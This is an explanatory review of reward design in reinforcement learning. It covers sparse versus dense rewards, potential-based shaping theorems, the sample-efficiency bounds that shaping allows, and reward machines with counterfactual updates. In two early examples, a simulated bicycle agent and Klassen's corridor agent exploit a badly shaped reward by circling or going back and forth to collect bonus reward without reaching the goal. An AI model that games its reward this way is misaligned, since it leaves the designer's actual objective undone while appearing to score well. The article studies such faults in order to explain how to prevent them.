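# Reward Specification and Sample-Efficient Learning: Can Learned or Structured Objectives Outperform Hand-Written Ones?

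## What does a reward function do, and how is learning speed measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number after each action or at the end of an attempt, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Atari games and Go, to control robots and, from about 2022, to make large language models follow instructions and solve problems. Nearly every task can have more than one reward function, and the choice can change how much practice the agent needs by a factor of thousands.

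A cleaning robot in a corridor of four squares, with a charger on square 4, illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the square the robot is on, and its *actions* are moving left and moving right (moving left from square 1 changes nothing). The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, which ends the attempt, or *episode*, and 0 for every other move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". A set-up like this is called a Markov decision process. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the robot needs no record of how it reached its current square.

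The robot's target is the *return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. The textbook definition, here from Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9. A robot that starts on square 1 and always goes right collects 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. From square 2 the return is 0.9, and from square 3 it is 1. These three numbers are the *value function* of the policy: the return to expect from each state. Under the coin-tossing policy the values drop to about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74, because the robot wastes moves. Value and reward are easy to confuse. Arriving on square 2 earns nothing, yet square 2 has a high value because the charger is near.

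### Reward, loss and what the designer wants

At the start of training, the robot has only estimates of each square's value. Suppose it estimates 0.5 for square 2 and 1 for square 3. It moves right from square 2 and receives 0. The reward plus the discounted value of the next square is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the old estimate was 0.4 too low. A common *loss function* squares that gap, giving 0.16, and the training update changes the agent to reduce this loss. Other algorithms turn the same rewards into a different loss. In the experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, a language model attempts each mathematics problem several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. An engineer can therefore change the loss without changing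 the reward, or the reverse.

The designer's objective is distinct from both the reward function and the benchmark score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, uses a robot arm as an example. The objective is for the arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function might add up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The benchmark score is the share of test episodes with a successful hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. An arm that never completes the hold can still collect plenty of reward for reaching and lifting, but its score is zero.

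Not every objective fits into a reward function in the first place. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which ones do. They begin with a designer's preferences over histories, meaning full records of what the agent observed and did. A reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a discount, reproduces those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four come from the standard theory of expected utility:

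- the designer can compare any two prospects;
- the preferences do not run in a circle;
- mixing the same third outcome into both options, at the same odds, never reverses a preference;
- a middling outcome is always exactly as good as some lottery between a better and a worse one.

The fifth condition is that putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. This factor is the discount, γ, which Bowling and colleagues treat as part of the goal itself, although engineers often treat it as a setting to tune. No such reward fully captures the objective of a designer who regards two goods as incomparable, or whose dislike of risk breaks the third condition.

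Where the conditions hold, they determine the reward up to its scale. A designer who cares only about reaching the best policy has far more freedom, because rewards that rank some histories differently can still share the same best policy. Potential functions, which assign a score to each state, generate one family of such rewards. The designer can then choose among rewards with the same best policy by how quickly an agent learns from them.

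### A code of 20 presses

The corridor reward is *sparse* because it is zero until the robot succeeds. A *dense* reward gives the agent informative feedback at many steps. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a sparse reward to playing chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which moves mattered.

An agent must open a door by entering a 20-press code on two buttons. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes. Suppose first that the agent receives a reward of 1 if the door opens after the twentieth press and 0 otherwise. Each failed attempt rules out only one code, so an agent that never repeats a code needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or about 10.5 million presses. An agent that guesses at random without tracking past guesses needs about twice as many.

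Now suppose the agent receives 1 after each correct press and 0 after each wrong one, and can finish the attempt either way. With only two buttons, a wrong press reveals the right one, so the agent knows the whole code after one attempt and opens the door on the second.

Information theory measures the gap between the two rewards in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The code contains 20 bits. Each press under the second reward reveals one of these bits. The first failed attempt under the sparse reward reveals little more than a millionth of a bit, because failure was almost certain anyway.

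The speed-up depends on how much the agent can learn from each reward about the choices it has to make, not on frequency alone. A reward of 1 for every press, right or wrong, would arrive just as often but teach the agent nothing. If the agent instead receives only the count of correct presses at the end of each attempt, it can work out the code in 20 attempts by changing one press at a time.

Theorists use similar examples. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one to prove a lower bound on learning from outcomes alone. Its version has two actions at each step, a hidden sequence of better actions, and a single noisy label for the whole attempt. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes of molecules, uses a "combination lock" with two actions and a reward only in the last state. For a lock of length T, random exploration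 needs a number of samples that grows like 2ᵀ, while a carefully designed strategy can need only on the order of T³ steps. Such a saving is possible only if the states contain some information about progress. The door with the 20-press code provides none, so it is a worst case. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that there is a fundamental gap between outcome-only and per-step feedback, but also identifies conditions under which the two are statistically equivalent.

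### Who supplies the information

A designer can write the first reward without knowing the code, because anyone can recognise an open door. Writing the second requires having the code already or being able to look inside the lock. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) makes the same distinction for practical work. In principle, a reward only has to specify what the task is, but practitioners usually add hints about how to do it. The paper proves that certain hints reduce the amount of experience an agent needs.

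An expert is the obvious source of hints, but providing them takes working hours. Human judges can supply information without programming, by choosing the better of two attempts, and the amount needed can be measured in bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how much a constructed reward reveals about the true one, which gives a lower bound on what the designer must communicate. A judge who answers yes-or-no questions conveys at most one bit per answer, so specifying a per-press reward for the door takes at least 20 answers. A single recorded demonstration of somebody entering the code contains all of that information.

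Knowledge can also come from earlier tasks. In the *TorsionNet* experiments, an agent learned to reach a target in a grid. The target was further away in each training stage, and the agent began each stage with what it had learned in the previous one. A language model can write reward code from a task description and the simulator's source code, using what it learned in its own training. In animals, the knowledge may come from evolution, which on one hypothesis gave brains their rich reward functions over many generations.

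The agent can also start with existing knowledge. This matters for language models because rewards seem to give them so little information. Thinking Machines estimates that a right-or-wrong reward provides about one bit per episode. At that rate, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, provided 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of adjustable parameters in even a small add-on to such a model. One bit is the most such a reward can provide, and an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets only about 0.08 bits from each. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every next token (a word or piece of a word) in a mass of text, provides far more information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had roughly three bits of storage capacity per training token.

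Yet reinforcement learning on language models often brings large gains within a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes within ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a two-part explanation, which it labels speculative. First, most of the bits in pretraining concern words that have no bearing on the task, whereas the few bits in the reward all concern success. Second, the pretrained model is already close to the behaviour that the reward favours. The door example supports at least the second part. An agent that already knows 17 of the 20 presses has only eight codes left to try, so it needs 4.5 attempts on average with the same sparse reward. In a language model, this prior knowledge comes from pretraining.

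### Fewer of what?

*Sample efficiency* means needing little experience to reach a given level of performance. The level has to be stated, because one method may learn quickly and then stall while another starts slowly and finishes higher. Bista therefore recommends reporting the whole learning curve alongside the time to threshold, which is when the score first passes a chosen mark. The unit of experience also varies. Robotics papers usually count environment steps, which are the agent's single actions, or complete episodes. For language models, the natural units are generated tokens and training prompts. Where people grade the attempts, their labels may be the scarce resource. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) treat checked examples as the limiting resource and ask which model and which density of reward make the best use of each one. Computing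 time captures work that none of these units measure.

A method can learn faster than another when speed is measured in one unit, but slower when it is measured in a different unit. The door example shows this if a person who has the code does the grading.

| Unit | Reward at the end only | Reward after each press |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the door opens | about 524,000 on average | at most 2 |
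| Button presses (environment steps) | about 10.5 million | at most 40 |
| Judgements by someone who has the code | 0 | 20 |

If attempts take little time, as in a fast simulator, and few people have the code, the "slow" reward may be the better choice. The essay *bits per sample* similarly notes that, by definition, bits per unit of computation equal samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. A richer reward raises bits per sample, but may lower samples per unit of computation if each reward value takes longer to compute.

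Thinking Machines first trained a language model on mathematics with a sparse reward, which took 70 updates. They then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy wrote its own solutions and the teacher graded every token, which made the reward very dense. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten updates, a seven- to tenfold reduction. Computation fell 50- to 100-fold because the copy could also learn from shorter texts and smaller batches. But training the teacher had already taken 70 updates, so the method saves nothing for someone who needs only one such model.

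A second comparison by Thinking Machines shows how much a result can depend on which compute is counted. It compared token-by-token grading with training on about two million worked solutions from a larger model, a number reached by extrapolation. Grading used one-ninth as much compute if the worked solutions were treated as already available, and about one-thirtieth as much if the compute needed to produce them was included.

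Searching for a reward raises the same problem on a larger scale. The *inner loop* trains one agent under one fixed reward. The *outer loop* is the slower process around it, in which a person or a program proposes a reward, looks at the resulting agent and tries another. In the main comparison of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight candidate rewards per round for five rounds, and most methods trained an agent for a million steps under each candidate. One search with these methods therefore trained 40 agents for a total of 40 million environment steps. A learning curve that shows only the winning agent's million steps leaves out the other 39 million.

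Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how many agents are trained with the reward it finds. If an agent needs one million steps with that reward and five million with the old hand-written one, each new agent saves four million steps, and the tenth agent brings the total saved up to the number of steps the search used. Hand-written rewards also have an outer loop, though papers seldom report its size. Experts find these rewards by trial and error too, a procedure nicknamed "graduate student descent".

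Can rewards that come from data, automated search, a language model or explicit structure train agents on less experience than hand-written rewards, once we count the resources used to obtain the reward? Where does the extra information in a better reward come from, and who supplied the resources to obtain it?

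## How can a different reward teach the same behaviour faster?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Random steering almost never brings a bicycle to a distant target, so they added a reward for driving towards it. Their first experiments did not penalise driving away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

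Engineers call extra reward of this kind *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016) reproduces the fault in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, using a road with four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. Moving right then gives 2 and moving left still gives −1, so a round trip gives 1. Without a discount or a time limit, the agent can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

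Now suppose the designer gives the four positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in score to the agent's reward for each move. A move right still gives a reward of 2, but a move left gives −4. The round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, proved that this repair works in every Markov decision process. The designer chooses any potential function Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

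F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The best policies with the extra reward are then exactly the best policies without it.

To see why, add up the discounted extra reward along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold.) The agent cannot influence −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

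Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, this form is necessary if the designer chooses the extra reward without knowing the task. Any other kind of extra reward changes the best policy in some task, though not necessarily in the designer's own. For example, with γ = 1, a penalty of 1 for every move to the left is not potential-based, because any potential gives a total of zero over a round trip and this penalty does not. In a corridor with the goal on the right, the best policy never moves left, so the penalty does no harm. If the goal is five squares to the left and gives a reward of 1, the same penalty makes reaching it a net loss of 4. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later described all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task,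 but using that wider freedom requires knowing something about the task.

The theorem guarantees that shaping is safe, and Ng and colleagues ran experiments to test whether it also speeds up learning. They used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward of −1 for each step. A move goes in the chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress. An agent d squares from the goal should therefore need about d/0.8 steps to reach it, so Ng and colleagues set Φ to −d/0.8. Agents with this potential learned faster than unshaped agents. So did agents with a potential half as large, even though it is a poor estimate of the number of steps remaining.

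In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential used only n, the number of flags collected so far, and t, a rough estimate of the steps needed for the course:

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

This estimate treats the five legs of the course as equally long and assumes the agent is halfway along the current one. It also sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate worked even better.

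### A corridor with a perfect potential

A corridor with states 0 to 10 shows why a different reward can speed up learning. Entering state 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving left from state 0 changes nothing. An agent that starts in state 5 and moves left or right with equal probability needs 80 moves on average to reach state 10 and receive its first nonzero reward. With a simple learning rule, that first success changes only the estimate for the last move before the goal. Later successes extend the updates back along the corridor, typically by about one state each.

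Now let Φ be the true value function, that of the best policy. It is 1 in state 9, 0.9 in state 8, and so on down to 0.387 in state 0, with 0 in the final state. The rewards in state 5 become:

| Move from state 5 | Task reward | γΦ(s′) | Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, to state 6 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Left, to state 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.590 = 0.531 | 0.656 | −0.125 |

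In every state, a step right earns 0, including the last step into the goal, and a step left earns a negative reward. An agent can therefore find the best move by comparing two immediate rewards, even if it has never reached state 10. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, states that with this potential, value iteration, a standard planning method that normally improves its estimates over many passes, finishes after one. But computing the true value function amounts to solving the task.

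In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) built a theory on this reduction in how far ahead an agent must look. Their *reward horizon* is the number of decisions an agent has to consider before the rewards identify the best next action. In the corridor it is 10 without shaping, because an agent in state 0 gets no reward in fewer than 10 moves, and 1 with the perfect potential. They analyse an algorithm that samples every policy within the horizon. From state 0 that means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences of moves without shaping and two with it. The algorithm's learning time grows exponentially with the horizon and depends on how many states a good policy visits, not on the total number of states.

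Most practical agents explore at random and do not enumerate sequences. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, therefore combined the number of steps the agent looks ahead with the number of random continuations it must sample to evaluate the states it reaches. By this account, the unshaped corridor needs only one step of lookahead, because moving right already gives a higher average return. If the agent moves right from state 0 and then plays at random, its return averages 0.019, compared with 0.015 if it first moves left. But the agent needs a great many samples to detect so small a gap. With the perfect potential, it needs to observe each move only once.

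Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact descriptions of 155 deterministic tasks drawn from Atari games, other video-game levels and small grid worlds. In 104 of the tasks, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the most reward on average if it acted randomly afterwards. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. Their measure, the *effective horizon*, predicted how reward shaping affects learning, which none of the earlier bounds they tested could do.

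### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes more simply what a potential does. The proof concerns *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps a table whose entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After each move, the agent shifts the corresponding entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state.

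Compare two such agents. One starts with the table Q and receives the shaped reward. The other starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s and receives only the task's reward, r. Suppose both make the same move from s to s′. The shaped agent's estimate is wrong by

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and the other agent's estimate is wrong by

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

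Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions are identical. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and still differ by exactly Φ after the update, so the same argument applies to every later update. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state does not change the differences between those values. Nearly all agents choose actions by these differences, so the two agents behave alike throughout training.

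A fixed potential thus gives this kind of learner the same help as better initial estimates. All the extra information comes from whoever wrote Φ, since anyone with Φ can compute the shaping reward from states the agent already observes. In the door example, the potential is the number of correct presses so far, and the reward for each correct press is the change in that potential. In the corridor, the perfect potential gives the value of every state, so the agent only has to learn where each move leads.

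Wiewiora concluded that designers who use tables should simply set the initial values to the potentials. With continuous states there is no table to fill, so shaping remains a convenient way to supply the same knowledge. The equivalence also shows that a badly chosen potential can raise an agent's search time from polynomial to exponential while leaving the best policy unchanged. In tasks with a goal to reach, an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find the goal. If the estimates are too high and the moves are predictable, the time is only polynomial.

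*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) proves a parallel result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In these methods, the potential acts as a *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return of every action in a state. A baseline doesn't change the average update, but a good one makes individual updates vary less, so the agent needs fewer samples for a reliable update. Agents usually estimate baselines from their own experience, but a potential can come from another source.

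Canonaco and colleagues derived their potential from a simplified version of the task. For a grid of eight rooms, they solved a small problem that contained only the rooms and their connections, and used its value function as the potential. Q-learning with this potential outperformed an earlier method that trains two agents at once. On three Atari games, a plain network with such potentials achieved scores comparable to or higher than those of networks designed for images. A person still has to define the simplified task, but that is often easier than choosing a potential for every state by hand. Others generate the potential automatically, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

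### How much experience can it save?

Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on the *regret* of an agent with a rough value estimate. Regret is the gap between the best policy's return and the agent's, summed over all attempts so far. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action, plans with a model built from those counts, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus draws the agent to unfamiliar states until it has checked them, and in the worst case it has to check every state.

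The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's true value V*(s), together with a factor β that bounds the error:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

With β = 1.5, an estimate of 0.4 means the true value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent uses these bounds in two ways. *Bonus scaling* makes the exploration bonus proportional to the estimated value of the states ahead. Without an estimate, the bonus must allow for a return as large as H, the number of steps in an episode. *Value clipping* stops the agent's own estimate for a state from rising above βṼ(s).

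Clipping reduces the exploration needed in a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the right. Suppose the true value of the starting square is 0.8 and the ceiling on the value of the first square to the left is 0.5. After enough visits to that square, the agent's estimate for going left falls close to 0.5, well below its estimate for going right, and it stops going left. The number of visits this takes grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two values, here 0.3. The agent then no longer explores any square it could reach only by going left, even though it has never seen most of them, so the *effective state space* in this maze is half the original one.

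Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in the regret after T attempts is

H × βṼ_max × √(S′ × A × T)

where Ṽ_max is the largest estimate, S′ the number of states left after pruning, and A the number of actions. The comparable bound for the unshaped algorithm has H in place of βṼ_max and the full number of states in place of S′. Regret per attempt shrinks with the square root of T, so the number of attempts that the bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to S′ and to the square of βṼ_max. Halving the states halves the attempts. A smaller βṼ_max saves even more, though not all of that requires detailed hints: in a task that pays 1 once, it is enough to know that no return can exceed 1. A further term, which grows only with the logarithm of T, covers the cost of ruling out the bad routes.

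In simulations on small mazes, the agent with both changes had the lowest regret, generally followed by the agent with clipping alone. The benefit was large in a double corridor, where the agent could rule out a whole arm, and much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning, especially in the corridors. Gupta and colleagues built their estimates by distorting the true value function, so the simulations measure how much a good estimate helps, but not the effort needed to obtain one.

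Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, found a much smaller figure for potential-based shaping. They studied agents that never restart and try to earn the highest average reward per step. The cost of a step is the largest possible reward minus the reward received. They consider the lowest expected total cost of travelling from each state to each other state, and call the largest of these values the *maximum expected hitting cost*, κ. Their regret bound for UCRL2, an established exploration algorithm, is proportional to κ whenever κ is at least 1.

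Their example has two states. The agent earns 0.89 per step in one and 0.90 in the other, whether it stays or tries to switch, and an attempt to switch succeeds one time in 20. With a maximum reward of 1, the agent forgoes an average of 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 in getting from the poorer state to the richer one and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 in getting back, so κ is 2.2. A potential of 0.1 on the richer state raises the reward for trying to leave the poorer state to 0.895 and lowers the reward for trying to leave the richer one to 0.895. The good action now earns more than the bad one in each state, but the agent still forgoes 2.1 in either direction, so κ falls by less than 5 per cent.

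No potential can do much better in general. Shaping lowers the cost of a trip in one direction and raises the cost of the return by the same amount, so the cost of the round trip stays the same. For the trip that originally set κ, the round trip costs at least the old κ, and the more costly direction always accounts for at least half of the round trip. Shaping can therefore at most halve κ. It can at most double κ, because otherwise undoing the shaping would more than halve it. The number of samples in Dai and Walter's guarantee grows with κ², so a potential can reduce that number by at most a factor of four.

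The theorem holds only if κ is finite and the best average reward is below the largest possible reward. The shaped rewards must also stay within the range the algorithm assumes, and a potential chosen without knowledge of the task may push them outside it.

Gupta and colleagues' agent can nevertheless rule out half a maze, because it receives its knowledge in a different form. UCRL2 meets the potential only as part of the rewards it observes. It treats rarely visited states as though they were as good as its observations allow, so it has to visit them to find out. A low potential on the left half of a maze therefore has no effect until the agent gets there. Gupta and colleagues' agent starts with a guaranteed upper limit on the value of every state, so it can dismiss a region after testing the entrance. The shaped reward alone does not contain that guarantee. As a result, pruning reduces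 the number of states in the bound for Gupta and colleagues' agent, while the UCRL2 bound keeps the full number however good the potential is.

Both results are upper limits on regret for agents that explore systematically. Dai and Walter suggest that shaping might matter more with discounted rewards, or for a simpler learner that mostly follows its current estimates and occasionally moves at random. Wiewiora's comparison of high and low initial estimates supports this suggestion, because the gap between polynomial and exponential search is far larger than a factor of four.

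### Why a correct potential can still fail

Practical results are uneven. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping made a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster than ordinary shaping did, although it was much less sensitive to the size of the reward terms. In *RECREG* (2026), a paper on training agents under safety rules, automatically generated potentials made learning in a grid world less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. With another learning algorithm, they caused the agent to settle on the safest available policy, which earned no reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theorems guarantee that shaping is safe but not that it helps.

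Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, identified one cause. A new Q-learning agent compares its first results with whatever estimates it started with. If every entry in the table begins at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for a move only when

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

In the corridor with the perfect potential, the threshold is 0.1 when Q₀ = 1. Even the best move earns only 0, so its estimate falls when the agent tries it. Every move the agent tries therefore looks worse than the untried ones, and it has to go through all the moves, often repeatedly. When Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.1. A step left from state 2 earns about −0.091, which is above the threshold, so the estimate for this wrong move rises. The agent then prefers it to the untried step right and repeats it until a random exploratory move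 corrects the mistake.

Müller and Kudenko saw this on a 25-by-25 grid. They used the true value function as the potential, which gave the agent the best guidance a potential can provide. Agents whose value estimates started at 1 or −1 did not converge in 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero learned quickly, but their performance took much longer to settle because they could not distinguish the best moves they had found from moves they had never tried. Starting the estimates 0.01 away from zero solved the problem.

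In a deep network, engineers cannot easily set the initial estimates, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except terminal ones. This adds b to the shaped reward of every move that does not end the episode, since γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b. If r is the task's usual reward per step, the right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

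For the corridor with Q₀ = −1, b is −0.1. The step left from state 2 then gets a reward of −0.191, which is below the threshold, so its estimate falls as it should. The order of the states by potential does not change. Müller and Kudenko tried several shifts for each of three starting values in a grid world that gave a reward only at the goal, using potentials based on the distance to the goal. Only the shift given by the formula led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

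The repair can cause problems when episodes end, because the potential of a terminal state must stay at zero. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers all other potentials by 20. The agent therefore receives a shaping reward of about 20 when an episode ends, even if it ran out of time. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. Runs with the correct shift either converged very quickly or did not converge at all.

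A constant shift also cannot correct potentials that rise too slowly. In a corridor of 20 squares with Φ = s/20 and γ = 0.9, a correct step from state 15 to state 16 earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.75 = −0.03, because the discount takes away more than the progress adds. Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially, so that even a small improvement outweighs the discount.

They then trained deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential rewarded a small pole angle. Agents with a shift of zero or below learned faster and ended with better policies than unshaped agents, while those with a positive shift scored close to zero throughout. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a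 valley, with a penalty of 1 per step, and the potential rewarded speed. Only agents with a shift of 0 or 1 solved the task reliably. The best policies came with a shift of 1, which cancels the penalty for each step.

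## What does the learner gain from seeing how the reward is built?

In Gupta and colleagues' maze simulations, the agent could dismiss half a maze because it was given the designer's knowledge as limits on the value of each state. Most agents don't get this knowledge and have to work out the rule behind their numerical rewards from experience.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, saw little reason to hide the reward function from the agent. An agent cannot know in advance how its environment will respond to its actions, but somebody has to program its reward, even if the agent is a robot in the real world. The designer has therefore already specified what counts as success and in what order things must happen. If the agent can read the reward program, it can learn more from each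 step.

### A reward machine for fetching coffee

Toro Icarte and colleagues write the reward as a *reward machine*, a type of finite automaton. It has a small number of states, events move it from one state to another, and each transition gives a reward. Their main example is an office drawn as a grid, in which the agent picks up coffee by reaching a coffee station and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking anything.

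| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches a coffee station | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |

Any other move leaves the machine in the same state and gives 0. Once the machine is in "Failed" or "Delivered", the agent can earn nothing more.

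*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the general form of a reward machine. The machine has a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀ and a set of final states F. When the events σ occur in state u, the rule δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next state and the rule δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward. A separate program, the *labelling function*, lists the events that occur with each of the agent's moves. In the full version, δᵣ gives a reward function for each machine state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies.

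Entering the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so the agent's square alone does not determine the reward. The agent therefore chooses its actions based on both its square and the machine's state, which makes the problem a Markov decision process again. The machine acts as a small memory. It can express sequences, loops, prohibitions and sub-tasks that the agent may do in any order, but it cannot keep an unlimited count of how many times something has happened.

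### Replaying each step for every machine state

Suppose the agent walks into the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary learner records only that the move earned 0. An agent that can see how the reward is built also looks up the "Has coffee" row and records that the same move would have earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this second record a *counterfactual experience*. After every move, their agent computes one record for each machine state and learns from all of them.

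With Q-learning, a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates that start at zero, this single visit raises the estimated value of entering the office with coffee to 0.5, even though the agent has never carried coffee. If γ is 0.9 and the agent later approaches along the same route, the estimate for the preceding move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. By the time the agent first picks up coffee, it may already have learned most of the way to the office. An ordinary learner gets no reward until it has fetched coffee and then happened to reach the office.

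The method needs an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning one that can learn about a policy from moves that policy would not have chosen. Q-learning is one, and it still converges to the best policy when it stores its values in a table. The proof relies on the machine state not affecting how the agent moves. If a full cup slowed a robot down, for example, the robot would learn less about walking with coffee from the steps it took without any.

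An agent with several tasks can share experience among them. The 2018 paper describes three office tasks whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states. The agent keeps 13 tables of values, one for each state, and updates all of them after every step, so its experience on patrol, including its mistakes, can improve how it delivers coffee.

### What the experiments found

In the 2018 experiments, agents had 50,000 steps to learn four office tasks. Over 30 runs, agents that updated every machine state quickly learned to do all four optimally, while ordinary Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the 50,000 steps. The ranking was the same in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks and a million steps, and in ten tasks where agents using neural networks had two million steps to learn to touch moving coloured balls in a set order.

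These experiments averaged results over several tasks, which favours a method that shares experience between them. In the later paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues also trained agents on one task at a time to address this. Over 60 runs on the hardest office task, learning from counterfactual experience still beat ordinary Q-learning, but by a smaller margin.

The largest gap was on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. It had to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for force. By the end of training with the DDPG algorithm and counterfactual experience, the robot completed about 9 laps in 1,000 steps. Without counterfactual experience, DDPG did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

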